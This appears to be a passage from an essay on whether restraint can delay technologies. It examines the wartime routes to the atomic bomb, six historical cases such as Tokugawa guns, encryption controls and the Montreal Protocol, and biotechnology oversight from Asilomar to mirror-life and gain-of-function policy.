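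A copy went to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had responded. According to the Nuclear Museum, he discovered that Briggs had put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Oliphant went to Lawrence, who helped him reach Vannevar Bush, the director of American wartime research. On 9 October 1941 Bush took the findings to Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he did not wait for the American scientists he had asked to check them.

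In *Piles of piles*, Reed (2020) calls the MAUD report the most important stimulus to the American project that summer. Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the British push. American scientists would not have given up on fission, since a team at Berkeley had already made plutonium and shown that it might work in a bomb, but a programme that began a year or two later would have missed the war. Wellerstein thinks removing Einstein, by contrast, would have changed very little.

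Bush's own part is harder to judge. Ord lists him among the people who held the programme back, while the Department of Energy stresses how quickly he moved. The two descriptions fit different months. Ord's fits June 1941, when Bush already knew what the British were concluding but his organisation approved less than half of the $583,000 that Briggs wanted.

The report that persuaded the Americans also greatly underestimated the cost. It estimated that a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times that. The American committee that checked the British work estimated a total of $80 million to $130 million for the project, which ended up costing nearly $2 billion. A more accurate estimate in 1941 might have dissuaded Roosevelt, though nobody can know.

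In *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?*, Wellerstein (2013) argues that the date of the bomb depended mainly on when serious work began, so an American decision in 1940 could have produced a bomb by July 1944. That may be too optimistic, because the Americans would have had to start without the completed British studies, and they did not isolate plutonium until early 1941.

Britain could not have built a bomb by itself during the war. The Department of Energy (2010) says that Britain lacked the resources while fighting for survival, so it reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its scientists to help. It did not test its own bomb until 1952. Because the American project needed British calculations to begin when it did, and Britain needed American factories, the two countries were joint causes of a bomb by 1945 and should count as one route.

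### A race with a rival that had slowed down

Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Many of the Americans shared that fear. In September 1941 James Conant, Bush's deputy, said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, 2014). In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943.

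Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. They largely did, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build. American fears peaked in mid-1942, almost exactly when Germany made its own programme a lower priority.

The German army had begun secret nuclear research in 1939, before the Americans had any real programme. But by December 1941 the army was in trouble outside Moscow, and it told its physicists that their work had to have a likely use in the foreseeable future. After a review in early 1942 it handed most of the project back to civilians. In June, Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer approved modest building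 work. German scientists went on experimenting with reactors, but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Historians disagree about why the German effort stayed so small. In the traditional account, which Reed and Ord both follow, Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly in January 1941, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce and vulnerable to Allied sabotage. If that is right, one better measurement might have given them a much easier route.

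Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They show that American and German physicists used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi and Bothe ran nearly identical tests within two weeks of each other, and neither could explain why so much of the expected impurity was missing. The important difference was the purity of the graphite. By the paper's corrected figures, Bothe's graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples. American companies could make graphite from unusually pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke, while Germany was short of coke of any kind and needed it for steel.

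Park and colleagues have the better case, because their evidence is the composition of the graphite and reports written at the time, whereas much of the older story comes from what Heisenberg said after the war. If they are right, correcting Bothe's error would not have given Germany a graphite reactor. A historian who imagines one past event going differently also has to check whether something else would have blocked the same route.

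Heisenberg's motives are similarly disputed. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), a sympathetic account, holds that he thought a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and was glad to be spared the moral decision. Ord thinks Germany had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. He puts more weight on the loss of scientists the Nazis had driven out. But Germany's spending on rockets doesn't show that it could also have obtained the coke, uranium and heavy water for a bomb. Germany was very unlikely to have a bomb by 1945, whatever Heisenberg wanted.

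The Allies did not slow down when Germany did, mainly because they did not know Germany had slowed. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was not serious, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 an Allied mission found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, once the race with Germany was over.

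By then there were other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still going on, and *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) reports that around March 1944 Groves told senior scientists that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Fear of Germany had started the project but was no longer needed to sustain it. In the delay model, a rival might slow down as soon as the leader stops, but a real rival first has to find out that the leader has stopped and believe it, and by then it may have found another use for the technology.

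### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Because the Soviet programme drew heavily on the American one, those four years don't measure how long the bomb would have been delayed if the Americans had refused to build it.

Soviet spies obtained a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. In 1943 they supplied two more vital facts, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that it would produce plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had thought any reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and the material that slows neutrons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed on details of the implosion bomb. Reed notes that the first Soviet reactor was based on an American design obtained by spying.

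This information did not lead to a full-scale programme. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises Holloway's research, the secret police chief Lavrentii Beria suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1950 the CIA thought as many as 460,000 people might be working on the Soviet bomb.

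Ord explains that Hiroshima mattered so much as an example because it showed everyone that a large enough effort to build the bomb would succeed. Before then, a government that paid for the unproven weapon risked spending a fortune and getting nothing if it had underestimated the cost.

Estimates of how much spying sped up the Soviet bomb vary. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, a delay of two or three years. Ord says the usual estimate is one to two years. Some historians would put less emphasis on spies. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, begins his account with a radium mine discovered in Central Asia in the late nineteenth century, and credits the scientists who prospected for radioactive minerals long before the war. Soviet physicists were also capable. They had made good progress on chain reactions by 1941,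 and Holloway says they later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

But these estimates remove only the spying. They assume that Hiroshima still happened and that Stalin still wanted to end an American monopoly. If the United States had never built a bomb, the Soviet Union would have lacked the stolen designs, the proof that a bomb was possible and its most urgent reason to build one. The delay would almost certainly have been longer than three years, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much longer.

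### How many independent routes?

Probably only one route could have produced a bomb by August 1945, and it combined British calculations with American industry. Germany had given up on a wartime bomb, Japan had about a hundred researchers and too little uranium, and the Soviet programme was still too small. If Roosevelt had turned Bush down in October 1941 and not changed his mind, there would very likely have been no atomic bomb in the war.

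There were at least two routes to an atomic bomb by 1960. The physics was public, several states could afford the work, and both Britain and the Soviet Union had scientists who knew how to begin. But the routes were only partly independent, since everyone who built a bomb after 1945 already knew that it could be done.

The war was also a common cause, but it was more complicated than the shared material in the redundancy model. It made the American government willing to spend 0.4 percent of national income on the bomb in 1944, and the entire project cost about as much as nine days of the war. The war also left Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union without the resources to compete. Without it, the American project would probably have started later and grown more slowly, but its rivals would have had more to spend.

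## How to compare a technology with past attempts at restraint

One developer who stops usually changes little if several others are close behind. Even so, people have sometimes held back a technology that many of them could have built. Past attempts can help show when restraint is possible, but they are varied enough to support almost any conclusion. A pessimist can cite the crossbow, which Christian armies kept using after a church council condemned it in 1139, and an optimist can cite the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

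An investigator should decide in advance what counts as restraint and success, and should look for attempts instead of successes, to avoid picking cases that suit the answer. Restraint here means a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could develop. Asking the same questions about each case also helps: who acted, how many routes there were to the technology, whether it had a substitute, whether anyone could detect cheating, and what happened.

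### A list of 160 cases

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate examples of technologies that people delayed, held back from or abandoned, though he warned that many needed much more investigation. He sorted them by whether one actor made the decision alone, several coordinated it or outsiders imposed it. He also subjectively rated how strong each restraint was and how far its lessons apply to advanced AI.

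His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), separates delays from deliberate decisions not to go ahead. In one delay, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In two of the deliberate decisions, a Soviet committee ended work on OGAS, an early version of the internet, and the United States gave up plans for a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Edward Teller's proposal for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

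The obvious objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they cost too much or didn't work well. Maas himself lists cost among the reasons for giving up nuclear-powered aircraft. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. A much better explanation seems to be that the batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which also made electric cars bad for touring. Other cases on the list involve no decision at all. For example, weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it.

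*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a much stricter test. It counts a case only if people had a strong incentive to pursue the technology and gave it up because of harms that would not soon affect them, such as risks to distant strangers. The group had investigated three cases: deliberately cooling the climate, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It valued cooling the climate at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. It listed about a dozen other cases as plausible without investigating them, so the difference between 3 and 160 is partly due to how much work each case takes.

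Maas replies that people also make the opposite mistake. When a state gives up a promising weapon because of its risks, later writers tend to assume it would never have worked. He says that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion does seem to have been the motive in a few cases. This claim is much smaller than "160 cases of restraint" and more convincing.

### Why the record misleads

Technologies that nobody built leave few records. The only record of a cancelled weapon may be a classified file, while weapons that armies used are well known. Suppose that half of 100 attempts at restraint succeeded, and that historians know about 90 percent of the failures but only 30 percent of the successes. They would count 45 failures and 15 successes, and conclude that restraint works a quarter of the time.

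Hindsight also makes the technologies people built look inevitable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible result was. People who had been told the result rated it more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Someone who grew up with nuclear weapons may find it hard to believe that Roosevelt could have turned down the atomic bomb project.

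Both effects make restraint look harder than it was. Lists like Maas's have the opposite bias, because he looked for restraint and had no reason to record every ban that failed. Like lists of simultaneous inventions, they don't give the total number of cases, so they can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

Six better-documented cases, including two clear failures, allow a closer comparison. Historians studied all six because they were important or surprising, so the cases are not a random sample either.

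### Japanese guns and British machines

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the country then largely went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, licensed gunsmiths, concentrated them in a few places and gradually ordered fewer guns. Perrin thought they could do this because Japan was hard to invade and because its large warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman.

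Perrin's critics have shown that this was not a general ban on firearms, although Maas calls it a 250-year ban. The historian David Howell found that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, and in some domains had more than the samurai did. Lords also kept guns in their castles, and samurai went on studying gunnery. The critics have better evidence about who owned guns, but Perrin was right that the technology stagnated. Most Japanese guns in the 1850s still used a burning cord to light the powder, long after European armies had stopped using this method.

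In Tokugawa Japan, one government controlled nearly every way to get a gun, because it had subdued the rival lords and restricted foreign trade. Its officials could inspect gunsmiths and check village registers. Swords were a good enough substitute in peacetime, and the long peace may have reduced demand for guns more than the rules did. These controls collapsed soon after American warships arrived.

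The British Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 and banned the export of cotton machinery from 1774 to keep the technology in Britain. Foreigners could get round this by recruiting British workers, smuggling parts, visiting the mills or inventing their own machines. They had no good substitute for the machines, since hand-spun yarn cost far more.

In 1789, when Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers and banned machinery exports, Samuel Slater sailed for America without telling anyone his trade. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, and by the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. His backers already owned similar machines, but nobody had been able to make them work. Customs officers searching crates for machinery couldn't detect what a passenger knew. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the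 ban on exporting machinery in 1843. The laws may have delayed some rivals by a few years, though war and a shortage of capital also delayed them.

### The supersonic airliner and encryption

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the American government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner. Boeing later won the contract, and because the government paid most of the development costs, Congress controlled the only American route to such an aircraft. Campaigners objected to the sonic booms, the possible damage to the ozone layer and the expense. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, and Boeing could hardly have continued the project in secret.

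Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner, but the Soviet Tu-144 and the British and French Concorde had already flown. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. It used a great deal of fuel, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Most passengers were content with ordinary jets, which were slower but much cheaper. Weak demand did more than Congress to limit supersonic passenger flight. Since opponents of the American aircraft had objected to both its noise and its cost, it is hard to say how far Congress's decision was restraint and how far it was a refusal to pay for a bad investment.

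The US government had much less success with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually get permission to export a product only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computers to try them and found the right one in eight days.

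The US government could restrict American companies, but the mathematics behind the encryption had been public since the 1970s and any good programmer could use it. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad. Supporters later exported its code legally by printing it in a book, which others scanned into a computer. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Officials had little chance of seeing who copied a file. They proposed a substitute, the Clipper chip, but it gave the government a way to read the messages and few people wanted it.

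The Clinton administration removed most of the controls on encryption exports in 2000. The controls had left many people outside the United States with weaker software for several years. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak keys meant for export, which attackers could exploit. So the restriction failed to stop strong encryption but had harmful side effects long after it ended.

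### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and useful in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned the chemicals from most sprays in 1978, but other uses continued. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required CFC use to fall by half.

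Fairly few chemical companies made the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of them. DuPont had cut back its research on replacements around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. So governments signed the treaty before every use had a good substitute, and the expected limits gave companies a reason to develop the missing ones. As replacements appeared, governments tightened the limits into a ban. They also helped poorer members pay for the change and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

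Scientists can detect large-scale cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted against illegal producers. The treaty's members have now phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. This is the clearest success of the six, although CFCs never gave a country the kind of advantage over its enemies that a powerful weapon does.

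### Nuclear weapons

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb when it first proposed international control. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in producing nuclear material, starting with uranium mining, so one body would have controlled a complete cut set. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

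The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, which was to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before setting up any system of control. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and Stalin was already building a bomb.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that ten would have them by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The difference doesn't prove that restraint worked, though people often cite it as proof. Kennedy was warning of what would happen "unless we are successful" in limiting nuclear tests, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

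The abandoned nuclear programmes are better evidence. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea all had capable scientists and dangerous neighbours. The United States' promise to defend its allies was a substitute for a bomb of their own, and the threat of losing that protection was a strong reason not to build one. This complicates the Mechanize essay's argument that states can't resist a technology with a unique advantage, because some could resist the bomb when an ally gave them part of its advantage.

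The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, states that have them commit to pursuing disarmament, and the treaty promotes peaceful nuclear energy (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their promise not to build nuclear bombs. Members declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and look for anything missing. For planning, the agency assumes that one bomb takes eight kilograms of plutonium, so it has to notice quite small losses. The original system concentrated on sites that states had declared. Iraq ran a large secret programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered its full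 extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many states have since accepted broader inspections.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that join and stay. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, but it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Stumpf (1995), who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, described the programme as a limited deterrent. By the end of the 1980s South Africa had less to deter, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Some historians also suspect that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors.

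NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* records that in February 1990 South African President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six complete nuclear weapons and an unfinished seventh. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year, but de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. He said the government had also destroyed the blueprints and that the country would "never be able to build a nuclear device again", according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. He was exaggerating, because South Africa kept the enriched uranium and its engineers kept their skills.

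Destroying the records made the weapons harder to rebuild, but it also made it harder to prove that they were gone. According to South African History Online, officials had to give inspectors thousands of pages of other documents to help them work out how much uranium the programme had produced. The IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled all seven devices. A government that wants others to believe it has disarmed might do better to invite inspectors before it destroys its records.

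### Can people uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could uninvent nuclear weapons in an important but qualified sense, although opponents of disarmament often say this is impossible. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. If building a bomb requires such knowledge, and designers retire without training successors, the knowledge is lost. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying instructions.

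Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article from that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives some of their evidence. Before Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to go there because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people. Even with the details Fuchs had passed on, Soviet scientists took slightly longer to copy the American plutonium bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. In the 1990s the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, who insisted that their computer programs could not replace human judgement.

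The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. A better example is the second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, which opened in 1952. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its designers had all the written information from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, one so badly that it did not knock down the tower holding the device. But they were trying new materials and designs, so even experienced people might have failed.

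Livermore also produced the best evidence on the other side. In 1964 it began an experiment in which a few young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a credible design for an implosion bomb, the harder of the two wartime types. The experiment shows that people could work out the design from public sources, but it doesn't show that they could learn to build the bomb that way, because the physicists did not have to make the plutonium, shape the explosives or assemble anything.

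Tacit knowledge can also become less important with time. Dennis notes that laboratories building an early cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, often needed help from one of Ernest Lawrence's students. Today companies can buy an accelerator with much of that skill built into the equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude bomb quite quickly.

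Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a secret weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first. This seems right, and the delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. Losing the designers would not be enough to make disarmament hard to reverse. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that this requires taking apart the whole system, including its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people. "Uninventing" the bomb would therefore make it slower to build again, but not permanently impossible.

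### The treaty in 2026

The NPT remains in force, but it is under more strain than it has been for decades. Its members review it about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a separate agreement on how to improve the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

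A failed conference does not release anyone from the treaty. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, says that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but do too little to carry it out. Non-nuclear members have good reason to complain, because the nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had already expired.

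Iran's possible withdrawal from the treaty is a more direct threat. In September the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations. In November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for a review of whether to leave the treaty, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. On 23 November a senior Iranian member of parliament said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the authorities, according to the Russian agency RIA Novosti (2026).

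If Iran left the treaty, it would be the second state to announce its withdrawal, after North Korea. One more departure would still leave the number of nuclear states far below Kennedy's figure, but Iran's neighbours might reconsider their own promises. Governments can also draw conflicting lessons from the attacks, since coming close to a bomb may get a state attacked before it finishes, while already having one may make it safer.

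### What the six cases have in common

| Case | Who acted | Routes | Substitute | Could others see cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | The shogunate | Few, nearly all under one government | Swords, in peacetime | Mostly | Guns remained, but improvement stalled for two centuries |
| British machinery | Parliament | Many, including emigrants and smugglers | No | Rarely | The machines spread abroad |
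| American supersonic airliner | Congress | One American, two foreign | Ordinary jets | Yes | The American airliner ended, but Concorde flew |
| Encryption | The US government | Very many | None that users wanted | Rarely | Strong encryption spread, and most controls ended |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Governments, by treaty | A fairly small number of producers | Yes, mostly after the limits | Yes, by measuring the air | About 99 percent phased out |
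| Nuclear weapons | The great powers and treaty members | Several, and more over time | An ally's protection, for some | Often, but not always | Nine nuclear states |

In the four cases where restraint achieved something, people could manage without the technology or had an acceptable substitute, and others had a reasonable chance of noticing a violation. The work also needed large facilities or a limited number of suppliers, which governments could control. In the two failures, the essential knowledge could cross a border in someone's head or in a computer file. The two cases that needed lasting cooperation between rival states, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons, also involved rewards for joining and penalties for cheating.

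This is weak evidence. A condition that has nothing to do with success but is present in half of all cases will be present in all four successes one time in 16. A historian who checks ten such conditions has a 48 percent chance of finding at least one that fits all four. The answers in the table also depend on judgement, since someone could reasonably say that peace, not swords, replaced guns in Japan.

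The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. A large factory, for example, is easier to see and control than a file. A better test would need dozens of cases, including obscure failures, and researchers would have to record the conditions in each case before looking up the outcome.

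## How far single bodies have controlled biotechnology

Biotechnology is harder to control than the atomic bomb because it doesn't require a uranium plant, and hospitals and drug companies use much of the same equipment every day. But for decades most geneticists depended on public grants, and the few who could do the most advanced work knew one another. Scientists, funders, states and treaty members have all tried to restrict some part of the field, and each could block some routes but not others.

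### Scientists: the moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the kinds of experiment that looked most dangerous.

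About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines.

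The letter had no legal force, but Berg later said that, as far as anyone knew, researchers everywhere had followed the moratorium. This was easy partly because the technique was about a year old, so few laboratories could use it, and most of those relied on grants from agencies that were paying attention. The scientists also gave up little, since they expected to start again soon. The moratorium delayed some experiments by less than two years, and nobody involved wanted to halt the technology.

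The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Genentech, founded in 1976 with private investment, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Companies generally followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1977, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on everyone who worked with recombinant DNA there, regardless of who funded the work.

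NIH relaxed the rules from 1979, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than Berg's group had feared. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on biological hazards in general. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the new policy would cover natural germs as well as altered ones. It would still be a condition of NIH funding, so, like the current rules, it would not bind organizations that receive none.

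### Scientists: the warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, estimates that one could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

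In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* against trying to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences of humans, animals and plants. Common Dreams reported that the group thought the bacteria could cause lethal infections in a substantial share of species. The group recommended that nobody permit research aimed at creating them, and that funders "make clear that they will not support such work", as quoted by the campaign site GMWatch.

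The warning has had some effect. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the warning's authors had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it, and they believe nobody is pursuing it now. Several American funders have said they will not pay for it. The authors organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies, the American government's advisers on science, to hold a workshop on the risks and possible rules. The proceedings were published as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

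People disagree about whether it is too early for a moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers see little sense in calling for one long before anyone knows whether the technology is feasible. But an early moratorium would disrupt little, because no company has a product to lose and no scientist would have to abandon much unfinished work. As Collingridge argued, technologies are easier to control when they are young, and in this case people have an unusually clear idea of the danger at an early stage.

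A better objection concerns research on mirror versions of single molecules, which could make useful medicines and can be studied without making anything alive. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says that pretty much everyone agrees with that judgement, but adds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult. If scientists stop only at the last step, the earlier ones may become routine and put the last within reach of many more people, but stopping much earlier would mean losing possible medicines. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare for government action. It thought that regulating the key enabling technologies would need more discussion.

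Berg's group asked for a pause of months, and work resumed as promised. The 2024 group wants people to refrain from creating mirror life indefinitely, unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe. Voluntary restraint may last for a few years, but as instruments improve, a small group with private money could eventually do what now needs a large programme. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who helped write the warning, told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". When the Chinese news site Huxiu covered the American policy in September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research.

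### A funder: the pause on pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives germs new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists do it to learn which natural germs might become dangerous and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered germ will escape or that someone will misuse the published results.

The argument became heated in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014, American government laboratories had a series of mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. That October, the U.S. government (2014) paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A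 Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, this covered projects intended to make those viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The ethicist Selgelid describes the laboratory mishaps as the background to the White House's decision.

NIH halted 21 projects, then exempted ten of them. Privately funded work could continue. The White House could only encourage researchers to pause, "whether federally funded or not", in a statement that the blog post *October 17, 2014 (Bis)* (2014) quotes. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review of each proposal, much as conditions had replaced the halt at Asilomar. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists, thought the review's principles were reasonable but wanted it to be stronger. The department soon let both bird flu teams resume.

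The gap mattered again in 2022, when Boston University reported an experiment with a modified coronavirus. NIH said the university should have consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had not needed permission.

President Trump ordered a stricter policy on high-risk life sciences research in May 2025, just as rules written under President Biden were about to take effect. The White House missed its deadline that September. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. The policy was released in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

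This policy is much stricter than the 2014 pause. It applies to any dangerous biological agent, not only three kinds of virus, and it forbids funding for seven categories of research instead of sending them for review. An independent board must examine borderline proposals. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the ban, and the board may audit up to a quarter of those who say it doesn't. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

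Federal funding gives the government some influence over research it does not pay for. A university that accepts any federal funding for life sciences must check all its research in the field and report each year on dangerous projects with other sponsors, but the policy only encourages the university to stop them. Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though refusing may count against them if they apply for funding later. According to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research by American organisations. The government also refuses to fund work in "countries of concern", but this does not stop research those countries pay for themselves.

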